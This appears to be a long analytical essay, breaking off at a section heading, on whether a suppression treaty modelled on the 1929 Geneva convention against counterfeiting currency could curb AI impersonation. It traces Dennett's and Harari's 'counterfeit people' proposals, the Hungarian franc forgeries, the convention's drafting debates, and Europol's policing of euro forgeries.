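# Could a treaty suppress AI impersonation the way states suppressed counterfeit money?

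## The proposal to outlaw counterfeit people, and what a suppression treaty does

AI impersonation is the use of artificial intelligence to make people believe they are seeing, hearing or dealing with a person who is not there. The imitated person may be real, as when a swindler clones someone's voice, or invented, as when software runs a social media account under a made-up name and face. Several writers have compared it to forging money and want the law to treat it about as severely.

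Counterfeiters can print one country's banknotes in a second country and spend them in a third. At Geneva in 1929, states agreed on a convention under which each of them punishes the forging of any country's money and helps the others catch forgers. AI impersonation crosses borders more easily than forged banknotes do. Whether a similar treaty could suppress it depends on what the treaty would forbid and on what treaties of this type can do.

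### Forged money and forged people

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known version of the proposal in *The Atlantic* in May 2023. Dennett argued that societies have punished counterfeiting harshly, often with death, for the thousands of years that money has existed, because it undermines the trust they depend on. AI now lets anyone make "counterfeit people" who can pass for real online. According to the extracts in *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Dennett wanted the law to forbid both creating counterfeit people and "passing along" such people. These bans follow the law on counterfeit money, which punishes the forger and also the person who puts forged notes into circulation, an offence lawyers call uttering.

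Dennett expected the fakes to succeed because of what he called the intentional stance, a subject he had worked on for decades. It is the habit of predicting and explaining a thing's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. Anything that seems to talk sensibly triggers this habit, and he thought even experts could hardly resist it. The companies, governments or rich individuals running the fakes could then steer people's attention and talk them into policies that leave them easier to manipulate. Alternatively, people would stop paying attention. Dennett thought either outcome would destroy the informed consent on which democracy rests.

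Dennett also modeled his remedy on the protection of money, in a passage that Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, picked out as a sensible proposal. Hardly anyone examines a $20 bill before accepting it, and Dennett took this as a sign that societies can keep forgery down to a nuisance. Under his proposal, AI output would carry a nearly indelible mark, like the anti-copying marks on banknotes, and phones, computers and televisions would carry software that interrupts a fake with a warning. He wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the mark or passed on technology without it. Developers would be liable for misuse of their products even without proof of negligence or bad intent.

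The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested a simpler rule in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, where the first regulation he proposed would require AI to disclose that it is AI. At a United Nations summit in Geneva in July 2023, he also compared fake people to counterfeit money. Mollman (2023), in *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’ for letting A.I. bots*, reported that he wanted 20-year jail sentences for faking people and for letting the fakes onto platforms without effective countermeasures. Before either man, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale had proposed a law of robotics under which machines should not "counterfeit humanity", as he told Selinger (2021) in *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity*.

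Harari and Dennett disagree about what a treaty should ban. Dennett would punish making counterfeit people. Harari told the Geneva audience that he had no objection to making bots, only to passing them off in public as human. He said an AI doctor could be extremely helpful, provided the patient knows it is not human. With money the distinction hardly matters, since a plate that prints convincing banknotes has almost no honest use. But the same language model can run an AI doctor that tells patients it is an AI and one that doesn't. A ban on making counterfeit people would therefore catch many developers who have deceived nobody, and Harari's version looks much easier for states to agree on.

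The legal philosopher John Danaher thinks Dennett's argument for outlawing counterfeit people is more than an analogy with counterfeit money. Dennett objects to forged money because it destroys trust, but his objection to forged people soon turns to freedom, and later to the survival of civilisation. Danaher therefore reconstructs the argument without the analogy: anything that risks destroying democracy or freedom should be a crime with severe penalties; counterfeit people risk destroying both; therefore making them should be such a crime. Nearly all the doubt about this argument concerns the second premise, which is a prediction that people will trust whatever seems human, that having to check everyone will erode trust, that the companies in control will exploit the situation, and that citizens will eventually disengage. Danaher is not persuaded. He thinks much of AI's threat to freedom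 has little to do with its seeming human, and he suspects that well-educated people are partly afraid for their own status.

Danaher's reading seems right. On that reading, the comparison with counterfeit money can show that states once agreed to suppress a kind of fake across borders, and how they did it, but it cannot show that counterfeit people are dangerous.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, doubts that forged money did society much harm, since in many periods it kept trade going when gold and silver were short. Forgery clearly hurt the sovereign, who paid salaries and collected taxes in the same currency and so needed to control it. Schliesser adds that the death penalty for forgery disappeared as power passed from sovereigns to parliaments. If this is right, states had a selfish reason to cooperate against forgers, because each had a currency to protect. Governments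 have a far less direct interest in whether strangers on the internet are human.

### Three kinds of conduct

The term "counterfeit people" is too broad for a criminal code because it covers at least three kinds of conduct, which harm different people in different ways.

Suppose a man gets a telephone call in his daughter's voice, saying she has had an accident and needs money within the hour. The caller is a fraudster using a likeness copy, an AI imitation of a particular real person's face, voice or manner. In *Mimetic AI Systems*, Bukingolts (2025) distinguishes the operator who runs such a system, the target whose features it copies, and the audience that sees or hears the result. In this case both the audience and the target are victims, because the father loses his money and the daughter loses control of her voice. With a fake sexual image, nearly all the harm falls on the target. Bukingolts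 cites a January 2025 projection that deepfake fraud would cost a cumulative $40 billion by 2027.

An undisclosed synthetic persona is an invented person, run by AI, whose audience does not know it is artificial. Harari imagines someone having a long online discussion about abortion or the Russian invasion of Ukraine with what turns out to be software. She wastes her effort, since the bot has no opinion to change, while the bot can keep refining its messages until one of them persuades her. Such a persona has no target in Bukingolts's sense because it copies nobody's face or voice, and the woman whose opinion shifted may never learn of it or feel wronged. Much of the harm falls on the public and grows with the number of personas. Pasquale told Commonweal that computer-generated faces could be used for masses of accounts that fake a groundswell of enthusiasm or rage. By early 2026 Harari was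 saying, according to The Christian Post, that bots had acted as "functional persons" on social media for at least a decade, and that countries that objected should have acted ten years earlier.

Some chatbots merely fail to disclose that they are chatbots. YouGov, the polling company, describes an experiment in which sales chatbots outperformed inexperienced salespeople as long as customers did not know they were dealing with a bot. When the chatbots disclosed what they were, sales performance dropped by 80%. The customers who didn't know may have bought a good product at a fair price, but they lost the chance to take that fact into account. Any competitor that labeled its own bot presumably lost business. The size of the drop also suggests that few firms will disclose their bots voluntarily.

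Real schemes can combine a fake identity with theft, as when a romance fraudster uses an invented face to empty a victim's bank account. The theft makes this criminal, whether the face is invented or belongs to a real person. A suppression treaty has to start from an existing crime, and taking money by deceit is a crime practically everywhere, while arguing about abortion under a false name mostly isn't.

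### How a suppression convention works

A suppression convention is a treaty in which states promise to make certain private conduct a crime at home and to help one another prosecute it. *Channeling Unilateralism* (Gardner 2015) lists terrorism, money laundering and firearms trafficking among the subjects of such treaties. States need them because international law bars a state from enforcing its laws on another's territory without permission, so its detectives cannot simply fly abroad to seize a server or arrest its owner. The legal scholar Boister observes that states express their sovereignty by enforcing their own criminal law, but that sovereignty also makes them rely on other states to reach an offender abroad.

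In the cloned voice example, a woman in country A copies voices and telephones pensioners in country B, who send her their savings. When the police in B start asking questions, she moves to country C. B has the victims and a motive to act, but the evidence is in A and the suspect is in C, and neither of those countries has lost anything. Gardner calls this situation the enforcement gap, because the states that have the evidence and the suspect are unwilling or unable to act, and the state that wants to act can't reach either.

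The convention begins to close it by creating a common crime, which A, B and C have each promised to put into their own criminal codes. No international court will try the woman. *Transnational Crimes of International Concern* explains that enforcement under such treaties is always indirect, through the domestic law of member states.

B's prosecutors then need evidence, such as call records, bank transfers and the contents of a rented server. They send A a formal request, and A's authorities collect the material under A's own law. This formal help between states in gathering evidence for criminal cases is called mutual legal assistance. A has to spend time and money on it, even though the victims are pensioners in B.

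Once B has a case against her, it asks C to extradite her. C will first check that the request meets the dual criminality rule, under which a state hands a person over only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. Courts generally compare the conduct, not the label, so B's "computer fraud" can match C's "obtaining property by deception". The promise to create a common crime helps here, because a request between two states that have both enacted the treaty's offence will seldom fail the test.

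C may also refuse extradition under the political offence exception if it regards the crime as political. The exception developed to protect rebels and dissidents from the governments they had opposed, and a judge is unlikely to apply it to stolen pensions. But suppose the woman had used much the same software to run four hundred invented citizens of B, all arguing against B's government in the weeks before an election. C may have no law against this, in which case the dual criminality requirement is not met. If C does have such a law, it may still call the case political, especially if it also dislikes B's government.

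C might refuse even in the fraud case, perhaps because the woman is its own citizen and its law forbids the extradition of citizens. The convention's duty to extradite or prosecute then applies, under which a state that finds a suspect on its territory must hand her over or bring the case itself. The International Law Commission's *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014) compares versions of this duty. In treaties modelled on the 1929 counterfeiting convention, the duty to prosecute arises only once a state has refused extradition, and states may choose whether to claim jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad. Under the stricter 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking, a state that does not extradite must submit the case to its own prosecutors, without exception and wherever the crime took place. About three-quarters of the relevant conventions since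 1970 follow the Hague formula, so anyone drafting a treaty on AI impersonation would probably start from the hijacking text rather than the counterfeiting one.

Under either version, C's prosecutors weigh the evidence as they would for any serious offence, and they may drop the case before trial.

C may also have joined without intending to do much. Gardner distinguishes states keen to suppress a crime from those that share the aim but lack the means, those that leave the work to others, and those that signed in return for aid or some other favour. Suppression treaties rarely include any means of coercion, and criminals can move to wherever enforcement is weakest. The woman in C can therefore still be left without help even if many states have signed the convention.

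### When the suspect works for a government

Now suppose that the woman works for A's intelligence service. A will not send B the server logs or prosecute her. C could still arrest her if she went there, but A could replace her within a week. A suppression convention commits states to punishing private persons. It does not by itself regulate what governments do, so A can sign it, make AI impersonation a crime, and still use AI to pose as invented citizens of B.

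B's only remaining legal complaint would be that A failed to prosecute. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that a state that fails in its duty to prosecute is responsible for a wrongful act of its own. The ruling concerned the Convention against Torture, which is unusual in dealing with crimes by officials, but that convention uses the Hague formula, so the reasoning may extend to other treaties that use it. The treaty would still not cover the campaign itself.

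Courts in third countries are an awkward substitute. When the International Law Commission drafted a code of international crimes in the 1990s, it exempted aggression from the duty to extradite or prosecute because a national court would have to rule on whether another state had committed aggression, which would conflict with the principle that equal states have no authority over one another. A judge in C would face a milder version of this problem if the case depended on whether A's government had ordered the personas.

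The same four questions apply to the record of the counterfeiting regime and to that of the newer laws and treaties that touch AI impersonation. Do the states involved punish the same conduct? Can any of them take custody of the suspects? Do their police share information in time to use it? What happens when the offender is a state?

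## The 1925 franc forgeries and the 1929 Geneva convention

The counterfeiting treaty grew out of a case in which senior officials had helped forge the money. In December 1925 Dutch police arrested a Hungarian colonel, Arisztid Jankovich, who was trying to change forged 1,000-franc notes in The Hague. Investigators traced the notes to Budapest, where nationalists had printed them at the state cartographic institute. The group's leaders were Prince Lajos Windischgraetz, a former minister, and Imre Nádosy, the chief of the national police. They claimed to be patriots striking back at France, one of the powers behind the Treaty of Trianon, which had cost Hungary about two-thirds of its territory in 1920. In May 1926 a Budapest court sentenced each man to four years.

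France took the matter to the League of Nations, the body of states founded after the First World War. According to the League's *Proceedings of the International Conference for the Adoption of a Convention* (1930), Joseph Paul-Boncour spoke tactfully for France in the League's Council in June 1926. He did not name Hungary, but mentioned that the country concerned was then receiving the League's help. He accepted that a country is not responsible for crimes committed by its individual subjects. But he said the criminals' rank and their alleged friendships with important people had alarmed the public in several countries, and that the trial and sentences had done little to reassure it. He saw a tendency to bring ordinary crimes into politics "under a pretext of patriotism".

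France thus chose to ask for better law against individual forgers rather than pursue Hungary's own responsibility, and nearly everything in the treaty follows from that choice.

### From a police congress to a treaty

Police forces had been working on the problem for some years. At a congress in Vienna in September 1923, K. H. Broekhoff, a chief inspector from Amsterdam, proposed that every country set up a central office against forgery, that these offices stay in permanent contact, and that one of them act on behalf of all. The congress agreed, and it also led to the International Criminal Police Commission, which later became Interpol. The Vienna police became the international clearing house for forged money.

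The Vienna office kept a register of forgers and their accomplices, stored samples of forgeries, and passed photographs and fingerprints between countries. By June 1926, according to a note from the Dutch government, 27 countries had central organisations of this kind, and two bulletins on forged notes went to more than 2,000 addresses. One bulletin existed because a monthly review might reach the police too late. The Austrian government told the League that its office already did most of what France was asking for, and that it mainly lacked official recognition by all the states concerned.

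France's foreign minister, Aristide Briand, made the request in a letter of 5 June 1926. He observed that forgers usually make and spend banknotes outside the country that issued them, because police there watch the forgers less closely and shopkeepers and bankers know the notes less well. Briand wanted courts and police to cooperate, states to punish the forging of foreign money about as severely as the forging of their own, and an international office to collect information. He cited the existing agreements against the traffic in women and in obscene publications as precedents.

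The League then took almost three years to reach a convention. It first sent a questionnaire to the central banks, and nearly all that replied favoured a convention. A "Mixed Committee" of criminal lawyers, prosecutors and bankers produced a draft in 1927, and 33 governments had commented on it by March 1929. Delegations from 35 governments met in Geneva from 9 to 20 April 1929, with the International Criminal Police Commission as an adviser. Vilém Pospíšil, the governor of Czechoslovakia's central bank, presided, and Broekhoff was one of the signatories for the Netherlands.

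### Making it the same crime everywhere

Before 1929 many countries punished the forging of foreign money much more lightly than the forging of their own, and in several it was no crime at all. Article 3 of the convention, printed in full in the U.S. State Department's *International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency*, contains a list of acts that every party should punish as ordinary crimes:

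- fraudulently making or altering currency, by whatever means;
- fraudulently uttering it, that is, putting it into circulation;
- bringing counterfeit money into a country, or receiving or obtaining it, with knowledge that it is false and with a view to uttering it;
- attempting any of these acts, or intentionally taking part in them;
- fraudulently making, receiving or obtaining tools "peculiarly adapted" to counterfeiting.

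The listed offences range from making the tools for forgery to spending a forged note. A courier who takes forged notes across a border commits a crime even if he forged nothing, and an engraver commits one by making the plate, before any note is printed. The wording about tools came from an amendment by the Italian delegate, Ugo Aloisi, who wanted the crime to cover only instruments intended exclusively for forgery. The committee agreed without discussion. A plate engraved with the face of a banknote clearly falls within the final text, while an ordinary printing press does not, even though a forger needs both.

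Under Article 2, "currency" means only paper and metal money that the law allows to circulate. Several delegates wanted a broader definition. Hungary proposed adding bearer bonds, and the Brazilian delegate asked for certain official stamps, which people had once used in place of coins on the trams. China's delegate, Lone Liang, objected that adding items would lead to endless discussion. The British delegate, Sir John Fischer Williams, pointed out that the League had convened them to deal with currency. The committee recommended leaving the other securities to a later treaty. This probably saved the conference a good deal of time because, as the German delegate had said, national laws on forged currency were already similar, while those on forged securities were not.

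Article 4 closed a gap that let some accomplices escape trial. Vespasien Pella, the Romanian delegate, described a Frenchman who, from France, helps an Englishman forge British money in England. France won't extradite its own citizen, and it can't try him either, because French law treats him only as an accessory to a crime that a foreigner committed abroad. Pella's solution was to add "intentional participation" to the list of acts in Article 3. Under Article 4, each listed act counts as a separate offence if the acts take place in different countries, so France can try the man for what he did in France, whatever happens to the Englishman.

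Article 5 requires states to punish the forgery of foreign money on the same scale as the forgery of their own, whether or not the other country does the same. Fischer Williams called the clause the "kernel of the whole Convention".

The Mixed Committee's draft had also required "adequate" penalties. The Soviet delegate wanted to keep the word because some forgers of Soviet banknotes had got away with a month or two in prison. Others feared that it would let an international court second-guess national judges. Hugh Wilson of the United States replied that the word was unnecessary, because every state would punish the forging of its own currency properly out of self-preservation, and Article 5 obliged it to apply the same penalties to the forging of foreign currency. The committee dropped the word. The treaty therefore contains no minimum sentence and relies on Article 5 to give foreign currency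 the same protection each state gives its own.

This argument works as long as every state has a currency it wants to protect. Turkey still wanted reciprocity, and Belgium suggested that equal punishment should wait until all the signatories had ratified. The committee rejected both ideas. Its Belgian chairman, Servais, later gave the practical reason for protecting even the currencies of countries outside the treaty. Belgians often accepted French and English banknotes as readily as their own, so a state that protected foreign money was partly protecting its own people from being cheated.

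The convention would have changed less in the Hungarian case than one might expect, because a court that sympathised with patriotic forgers could have been just as lenient under it. Hungary's delegate told the conference that his country's law already treated foreign and national money alike and needed no amendment. The outcome of a particular trial had upset the French, but Article 5 governs the scale of penalties in the code, not the judge's choice within it. A protocol to the convention also leaves each state free to pardon offenders, grant amnesties and decide when a lighter sentence is justified.

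### What makes a forgery fraudulent

Three of the five items on the list contain the word "fraudulent", and the delegates spent much of their first legal session on what it meant. Hayashi, the Japanese delegate, asked whether forgery was fraudulent only if the forger meant to put the money into circulation, as the law in some countries provided. He imagined a private bank that has to keep a certain reserve. An inspector arrives unexpectedly, and the bank makes up the amount with counterfeit notes that it never means to spend. He said this was not counterfeiting under Japanese law.

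The chairman answered with an example of his own. A man prints false banknotes, fills a chest with them and shows it to a neighbour, who is impressed and sells him a horse on credit. The notes never leave the chest, but the chairman thought the man was plainly a forger. On his reading, "fraudulent" means that the person intends to obtain an illicit profit for himself or for someone else. Forgers usually make that profit by circulating the notes, but the crime of making them doesn't require circulation. The committee kept the word. Professor Givanovitch of Yugoslavia correctly complained that legislators interpret it in different ways, but few supported him.

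This definition would probably have covered the Hungarian plotters. A man who exchanges forged francs for the good of his country still obtains money by deceit, no matter who gets it. It is less clear that the definition covers someone who spreads forged notes only to damage a currency and gains nothing from it. The same problem would arise with a fake online persona that never asks anyone for money.

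The delegates also disagreed about people who merely passed on counterfeit notes. The Portuguese delegate, Caeiro da Matta, wanted to punish anyone who passed counterfeit money, even without criminal intent. The chairman thought this stretched the treaty too far, and the proposal lapsed. Albania's delegate then described an imaginary brother, Luke, who forges Romanian notes, uses them to buy a country house near London from a wealthy Romanian, and later dies. Months later the Romanian, suspecting nothing, puts the notes into circulation. The delegate asked whether Britain would extradite the Romanian. Fischer Williams thought it highly unlikely that a court would allow it for a man who had acted in good faith. Norway went further and formally reserved the right to refuse extradition even for someone who knowingly passed on a forgery, if that person had originally accepted the note as genuine.

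The German delegate, Wolfgang Mettgenberg, also distinguished possessing false coins from acquiring them. Under German law, a man who inherited false coins from his grandfather committed no crime by having them, even if he planned to spend them, but he would commit one if he acquired such coins for that purpose. Several delegates wanted to punish possession itself, but the final text instead covers receiving and obtaining.

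Together, these decisions leave many fakes unpunished. Under the convention, a false banknote involves a crime only if someone makes, moves or uses it with a dishonest purpose, and a prosecutor has to prove that purpose.

### Reaching a forger abroad

The agreed definition is of little use against a forger who has left the country until somebody can arrest and try him. Articles 8 to 10 deal with this, and they are complicated because the states at Geneva had two incompatible systems.

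Most continental European states refused to extradite their own citizens but could try them at home for crimes committed abroad. Britain and the United States had no objection in principle to extraditing their citizens but could rarely try anyone for a crime committed abroad. Fischer Williams explained that in Britain witnesses had to testify in person, and a British court could not compel a foreigner to come.

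Article 8 requires countries that don't extradite their nationals to punish a national who forges money abroad and comes home as if he had done it at home, even if he became a citizen after the crime. Pella gave the example of a Polish woman who forges money in Poland, moves to Romania and acquires Romanian nationality by marrying a Romanian. Without the clause about later citizenship, she would have gone free, because Romania couldn't extradite its own national and Romanian law didn't cover a crime she had committed abroad as a foreigner.

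Article 9 covers foreigners who have committed the crime abroad, and its duty to prosecute is much weaker. It binds only countries whose law allows such prosecutions as a general rule, and only after another state has asked for extradition and the country has had to refuse "for some reason which has no connection with the offence". This is the looser form of the duty to extradite or prosecute. The chairman gave the example of Belgium, some of whose treaties allowed extradition only to the country where the crime took place. If the country whose money was forged asked for a man who had forged it elsewhere, Belgium would have to refuse, and Article 9 would then require Belgium to prosecute him itself.

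Under Article 10, the listed crimes count as grounds for extradition in every extradition treaty between the parties, present or future, so governments did not have to renegotiate dozens of treaties. States that extradite without a treaty recognise the same crimes as extraditable among themselves. But the article leaves the decision to the law of the country that receives the request, so each state keeps its usual exceptions.

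Mettgenberg noticed that one kind of forger could still escape. Suppose an Englishman forges money in Germany and gets home before the police find him. The extradition treaty between the two countries excluded their own nationals, so Britain didn't have to hand him over, and British courts could not normally try him for what he had done in Germany. Mettgenberg proposed a clause requiring countries that accept the extradition of their nationals in principle to extradite them in counterfeiting cases. Wilson admitted the problem was real and said he "candidly did not see how to prevent it". The United States would not surrender its citizens to countries that refused to surrender theirs. Fischer Williams offered to consider changes to individual treaties but said the German clause would make it impossible for Britain to accept the convention. The clause does not appear in the final text.

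Accounts differ on how much such gaps mattered in practice. The introduction to the proceedings describes extradition before the treaty as usually very difficult and often impossible. Fischer Williams told the committee that he knew of no forger who had escaped because of difficulties over extradition, although he allowed that there might be some. Another delegation did know of such cases. An expert from the US Treasury had assured Wilson that Americans seldom took part in forging foreign money abroad. Fischer Williams and Wilson were both defending their countries' refusal to go further, which makes their reassurances somewhat weaker evidence.

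### Patriots and political crimes

That delegation came from Hungary, where a short-lived communist government had ruled in 1919. After it fell, its leaders, the People's Commissars, fled abroad. The new government asked several states to extradite them on charges of forging Hungarian currency and the stamps that made certain foreign notes valid. Those states refused because they considered the forgeries political. The Hungarian delegate, Szondy, complained that they did so even for forgeries the revolution had not needed in order to survive. So the country whose nationalists had forged francs for patriotic reasons had also seen other states excuse the forgery of its own currency as political.

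Many of the delegates had come to Geneva to end the use of politics as an excuse for forgery. Paul-Boncour had asked in 1926 for a declaration that nothing could give forgery a political character. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia, whose currency Hungarians had also forged, agreed with him in the Council. Seventeen central banks, including Hungary's, had told the League that states should always treat forgery as an ordinary crime. A group of lawyers on the Mixed Committee had drafted a clause to that effect, with no exceptions.

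The full Mixed Committee weakened it. Its draft provided only that a political motive "is not enough" to make forgery a political offence. As an example of what would be enough, the committee's report described rebels who hold power for a time, issue money in the name of the state, and face prosecution for it once the old government returns.

Pella attacked this text at length. The draft had already rejected the subjective theory, under which the offender's motive makes a crime political. Under the objective theory, a crime is political if it injures only the political order of one state. Pella argued that forgery never fits this description, because false money damages commerce and trust in payment everywhere. He thought the example of the rebels proved nothing, since a revolutionary government actually in power may issue money like any other, and what it issues isn't counterfeit. He conceded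 that revolutionaries who forged the money of the state they were fighting, as people had done during the French Revolution, might sometimes count as political offenders. But he called it "ridiculous" to extend this to a group that forged another country's money out of hostility to that country.

His opponents were defending political asylum, not patriotic forgers. The Netherlands could imagine someone circulating large quantities of false notes to bring down a currency for political ends, and wanted to remain free to decide such a case itself. Mettgenberg said that Germany would accept no formula that affected political asylum, and that any exception it ever made would be for crimes against human life. Fischer Williams thought the problem might come up in "the millionth case", but he too wanted to allow for it, and he begged the committee not to try to define a political crime.

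I take Pella to have had the better of the argument about forgery and his opponents the better of the argument about treaties.

A state that cares about political asylum may refuse to join a treaty that bars all forgers from claiming it, even though such a rule is easy to justify.

A small sub-committee resolved the dispute by separating domestic punishment from extradition. Article 3 makes every forgery an ordinary crime under domestic law, so a convicted forger cannot claim the milder treatment that some countries gave to political prisoners. Article 10 leaves extradition to the law of the country that receives the request, and that country can still decide that a particular forgery was political. Caeiro da Matta tried to insert the words "always" and "exclusively" into Article 3 but failed.

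Under the compromise, a state that refuses extradition because it considers a forgery political does not seem to have a duty to prosecute under Article 9, because its reason for refusing is connected with the offence. Article 8 contains a similar exception for a state's own nationals, which applies where the state could not have extradited a foreigner in a similar case. Pella thought this exception was about crimes too old to prosecute, but the chairman read it as covering political crimes as well. Under Article 18, however, no country should ever let forgers go unpunished. On the chairman's reading, a patriotic forger who reached a sympathetic country might avoid extradition, and the treaty might not require that country to hold a trial.

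Pella accepted the result as a minimum and drafted an optional protocol for states that wanted more. Its signatories agreed to treat forgery as an ordinary offence when extraditing to one another. By the end of 1929, when the period for signature closed, 31 governments had signed the convention but only 12 had signed the protocol: Austria, Bulgaria, Colombia, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Panama, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Spain and Yugoslavia. France, which had started the process by asking for such a rule, did not sign the protocol, and neither did Hungary, Germany, Britain or the Netherlands.

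### Direct contact between the police

Paul-Boncour also complained that every request in the franc affair had to go through diplomats, a problem the conference dealt with more successfully than his first complaint. Searches for forged money have to be fast and fairly secret, and he said that going through diplomats had made it almost impossible for the countries under attack to protect themselves.

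Articles 12 to 15 turned Broekhoff's 1923 scheme into treaty law. Each country organises its investigations through a single central office, which collects everything known about counterfeiting. The office stays in close contact with the bank that issues the money, the domestic police and the central offices of other countries, to which it writes directly.

Each office is supposed to send the others cancelled specimens of its country's genuine notes, so that a detective in Lisbon can compare a suspicious Polish note with a real one. It should also tell them when its country issues new money or withdraws old money. When it discovers a forgery, it should send a photograph or, if possible, a specimen, along with a technical description that only the bank whose notes were forged may write. In urgent cases the police can send a short description first. The offices should also report arrests and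 convictions and, where possible, forgers' movements, fingerprints and photographs.

The convention, however, requires an office to send specimens only "so far as it considers expedient", and similar words apply to its notices about new money, forgeries and arrests. A state that shares nothing can therefore say that it did not find sharing expedient, and another state would have trouble proving a breach. But central banks and police forces had a strong interest in learning about forgeries of their own notes, and the quickest way to get such warnings was to send warnings to others. The 27 offices that existed in 1926 had been set up without any treaty obligation.

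Article 16 covers mutual legal assistance, which at the time took the form of "letters of request". Courts and prosecutors should preferably send these letters directly to each other, through the central offices where possible. The letters may also go through the two justice ministries, or through a diplomat who delivers them directly to the competent authority. Each state chooses which of these routes it will accept, and keeps its old procedure until it has chosen. A state executes a request only within the limits of its own law. This was much less than Paul-Boncour had wanted, but it let willing states bypass the foreign ministries.

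Switzerland wanted to split the convention in two, because it could ratify the police arrangements quickly but needed a unified penal code before it could ratify the criminal clauses. The committee insisted on a single treaty. The Swiss signed anyway and declared that they would apply the administrative part as far as they could once the convention came into force. The conference's Final Act similarly invited governments to set up central offices even before ratifying and to keep using the Vienna office in the meantime.

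### Who joined, and what became of extradition

The convention needed five ratifications to come into force. Spain, Bulgaria, Estonia, Portugal and Yugoslavia ratified it in 1930, and it took effect on 22 February 1931, according to the official list of parties in the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency*. The Soviet Union joined that July, and Germany and Hungary followed in 1933. By the start of the Second World War, 28 states had joined.

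Britain and France, two of the most important states, were missing. During the debate on Article 5, Servais had called their failure to ratify an "impossible case", and Fischer Williams had warned that some signatory might need ten or twenty years. France ratified in March 1958 and Britain in July 1959. Hungary, where the scandal began, was bound by the treaty a quarter of a century before France.

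Article 23 caused part of the delay elsewhere, because a state that ratified the convention thereby confirmed that its laws already conformed to it. Denmark postponed the treaty's effect until its new penal code was in force, and Switzerland did not ratify until 1948. The requirement also made ratification more meaningful, at least for states that took it seriously. The Philippines joined in 1971 without accepting what Fischer Williams had called the kernel, through a reservation that suspended Articles 5 and 8 until it had amended its own law.

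Many former colonies and other new states joined the convention in the 1960s, and the number of parties has grown slowly since. Moldova acceded in March 2025. Albania ratified in April 2026, 97 years after signing, according to the entry *International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. With these two, the convention has 86 parties.

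The United States is still not a party to the convention. Wilson signed it in July 1929, but the U.S. State Department notes that the government did not submit it to the Senate. At Geneva the Americans had warned that, for constitutional reasons, they could recommend the necessary legislation but could not promise it. China, India and Japan also signed and never ratified. So the treaty does not bind four of the world's largest economies, including the United States, whose currency a notorious state forger later counterfeited.

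Some parties also do not accept a court's supervision. Article 19 sends disputes to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, or to arbitration. Paul-Boncour had hoped this would one day let a state take another to court over an affair like the Hungarian one. The Soviet Union declared at signature that it did not intend to use the Permanent Court, and Algeria, Indonesia, Malaysia and Morocco later made reservations to the article. Even where Article 19 applies, it is little help against a government that forges money itself, because the convention does not forbid that.

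It is much harder to tell whether the treaty brought forgers to trial in the countries that wanted them. The conference minutes stop in 1929, and the lists of parties record only ratifications and reservations. These sources contain no example of an extradition under the convention, but we can't infer from them how many there were, if any.

The cases the delegates discussed all came before the treaty, and they are not encouraging. Besides the case of the People's Commissars, they heard about the forgery of Soviet money. The Soviet delegate Liubimov said that a French inquiry into one such forgery had been open since February 1927 and was still unfinished. A German inquiry had begun that August but stopped for a time in July 1928, when the accused received an amnesty. The convention would have helped with some of these problems, since it made forgery extraditable under every existing treaty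 and gave prosecutors a quicker way to request evidence. It would not have prevented the amnesty or obliged anyone to hand over the commissars.

There is better evidence that states have used the convention's articles on police work. From 2006, members of the European Union notified the United Nations that Europol, the EU's police agency, would carry out the central-office functions in Articles 12 to 15 for the euro.

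## The euro: shared policing and shared technique

Europol took on this work because twelve countries had come to share a currency. Some delegates at Geneva had asked for reciprocity, and the euro provides it automatically, because a note forged in Italy and spent in Finland undermines the money that Italians use too. The 1929 design should therefore work at least as well for the euro as it does anywhere else.

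*Council Decision 2005/511/JHA* (Council of the European Union, 2005) makes Europol the central office for the euro under the 1929 convention. Europol gathers everything that might help an investigation into forged euros and forwards it without delay to the member states' central offices, which keep their role for all other currencies. It also writes directly to central offices outside the Union, so police there have a single contact for questions about the euro. Much of the decision's wording comes from the convention, including the loophole that lets a central office share only what it considers expedient.

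Interpol does similar work for most other currencies. INTERPOL's *Counterfeit currency* explains that Interpol's laboratory gives each newly discovered forgery an international number, so police in two countries can tell when their fakes came from the same producer. Interpol doesn't number dollar or euro forgeries this way, but it does pass on European warnings about new euro forgeries.

### From a shop till to a police file

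*Council Regulation (EC) No 1338/2001* (2001), as amended in 2008, requires banks, bureaux de change, cash transport firms and casinos that fill cash machines to check euro notes before putting them back into circulation. They must withdraw any notes they have good reason to think are false and hand them to the authorities at once. Member states must penalise businesses that fail to do so. The 1929 convention put no such duty on private businesses.

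The baker loses her €50, because nobody reimburses people who accept a fake in good faith. This gives her a reason to spend the note quietly if she spots the fake before anyone else does, but reimbursing her would be worse. Australia's note issuer used to give the public £4 for every forged £5 note. Finlay and Francis point out in *A Brief History of Currency Counterfeiting* that this rewarded forgery, and the issuer ended the practice after a run of forgeries around 1921.

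The note goes next to France's national analysis centre, where technicians compare it with known types. The European system puts two fakes in the same class only if there is proof that they come from the same source. One class, 50P5, consists of €50 notes that Italian police traced to a print shop near Naples in 2006. If the baker's note matches a known class, it is added to the European Central Bank (ECB) database, along with the place where it turned up. If it is a new type, the centre sends it to the ECB in Frankfurt, where analysts classify it and report the result to the national authorities and Europol. Their laboratory keeps nearly 1,000 fakes in an iron cabinet that takes two people to open, since each knows only part of the combination (Business Recorder, 2021).

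Meanwhile the French police report the case to their national central office, which passes it to Europol. An analyst there can see that the note from Lyon matches the ones a courier was carrying in Prague, and that they all came off the same press.

Knowing where a forged note was made doesn't always lead to the printers' arrest. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013) describes a 2009 Czech investigation into a gang distributing forged €100 notes. The notes' class linked them to one of Europe's biggest production areas, in Italy. The Czechs needed an undercover agent there to reach the printers, but the Italian authorities could neither admit a foreign agent nor supply one of their own, so the investigation got no further than the distributors. An Italian investigation that began in 2005 was more successful. By January 2009 it had led to 107 arrest warrants and uncovered four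 workshops and a network that moved the notes abroad through Italian emigrants. The gang had built up its distribution particularly in Lithuania, where the minimum penalty was a fine.

### A floor under the maximum sentence

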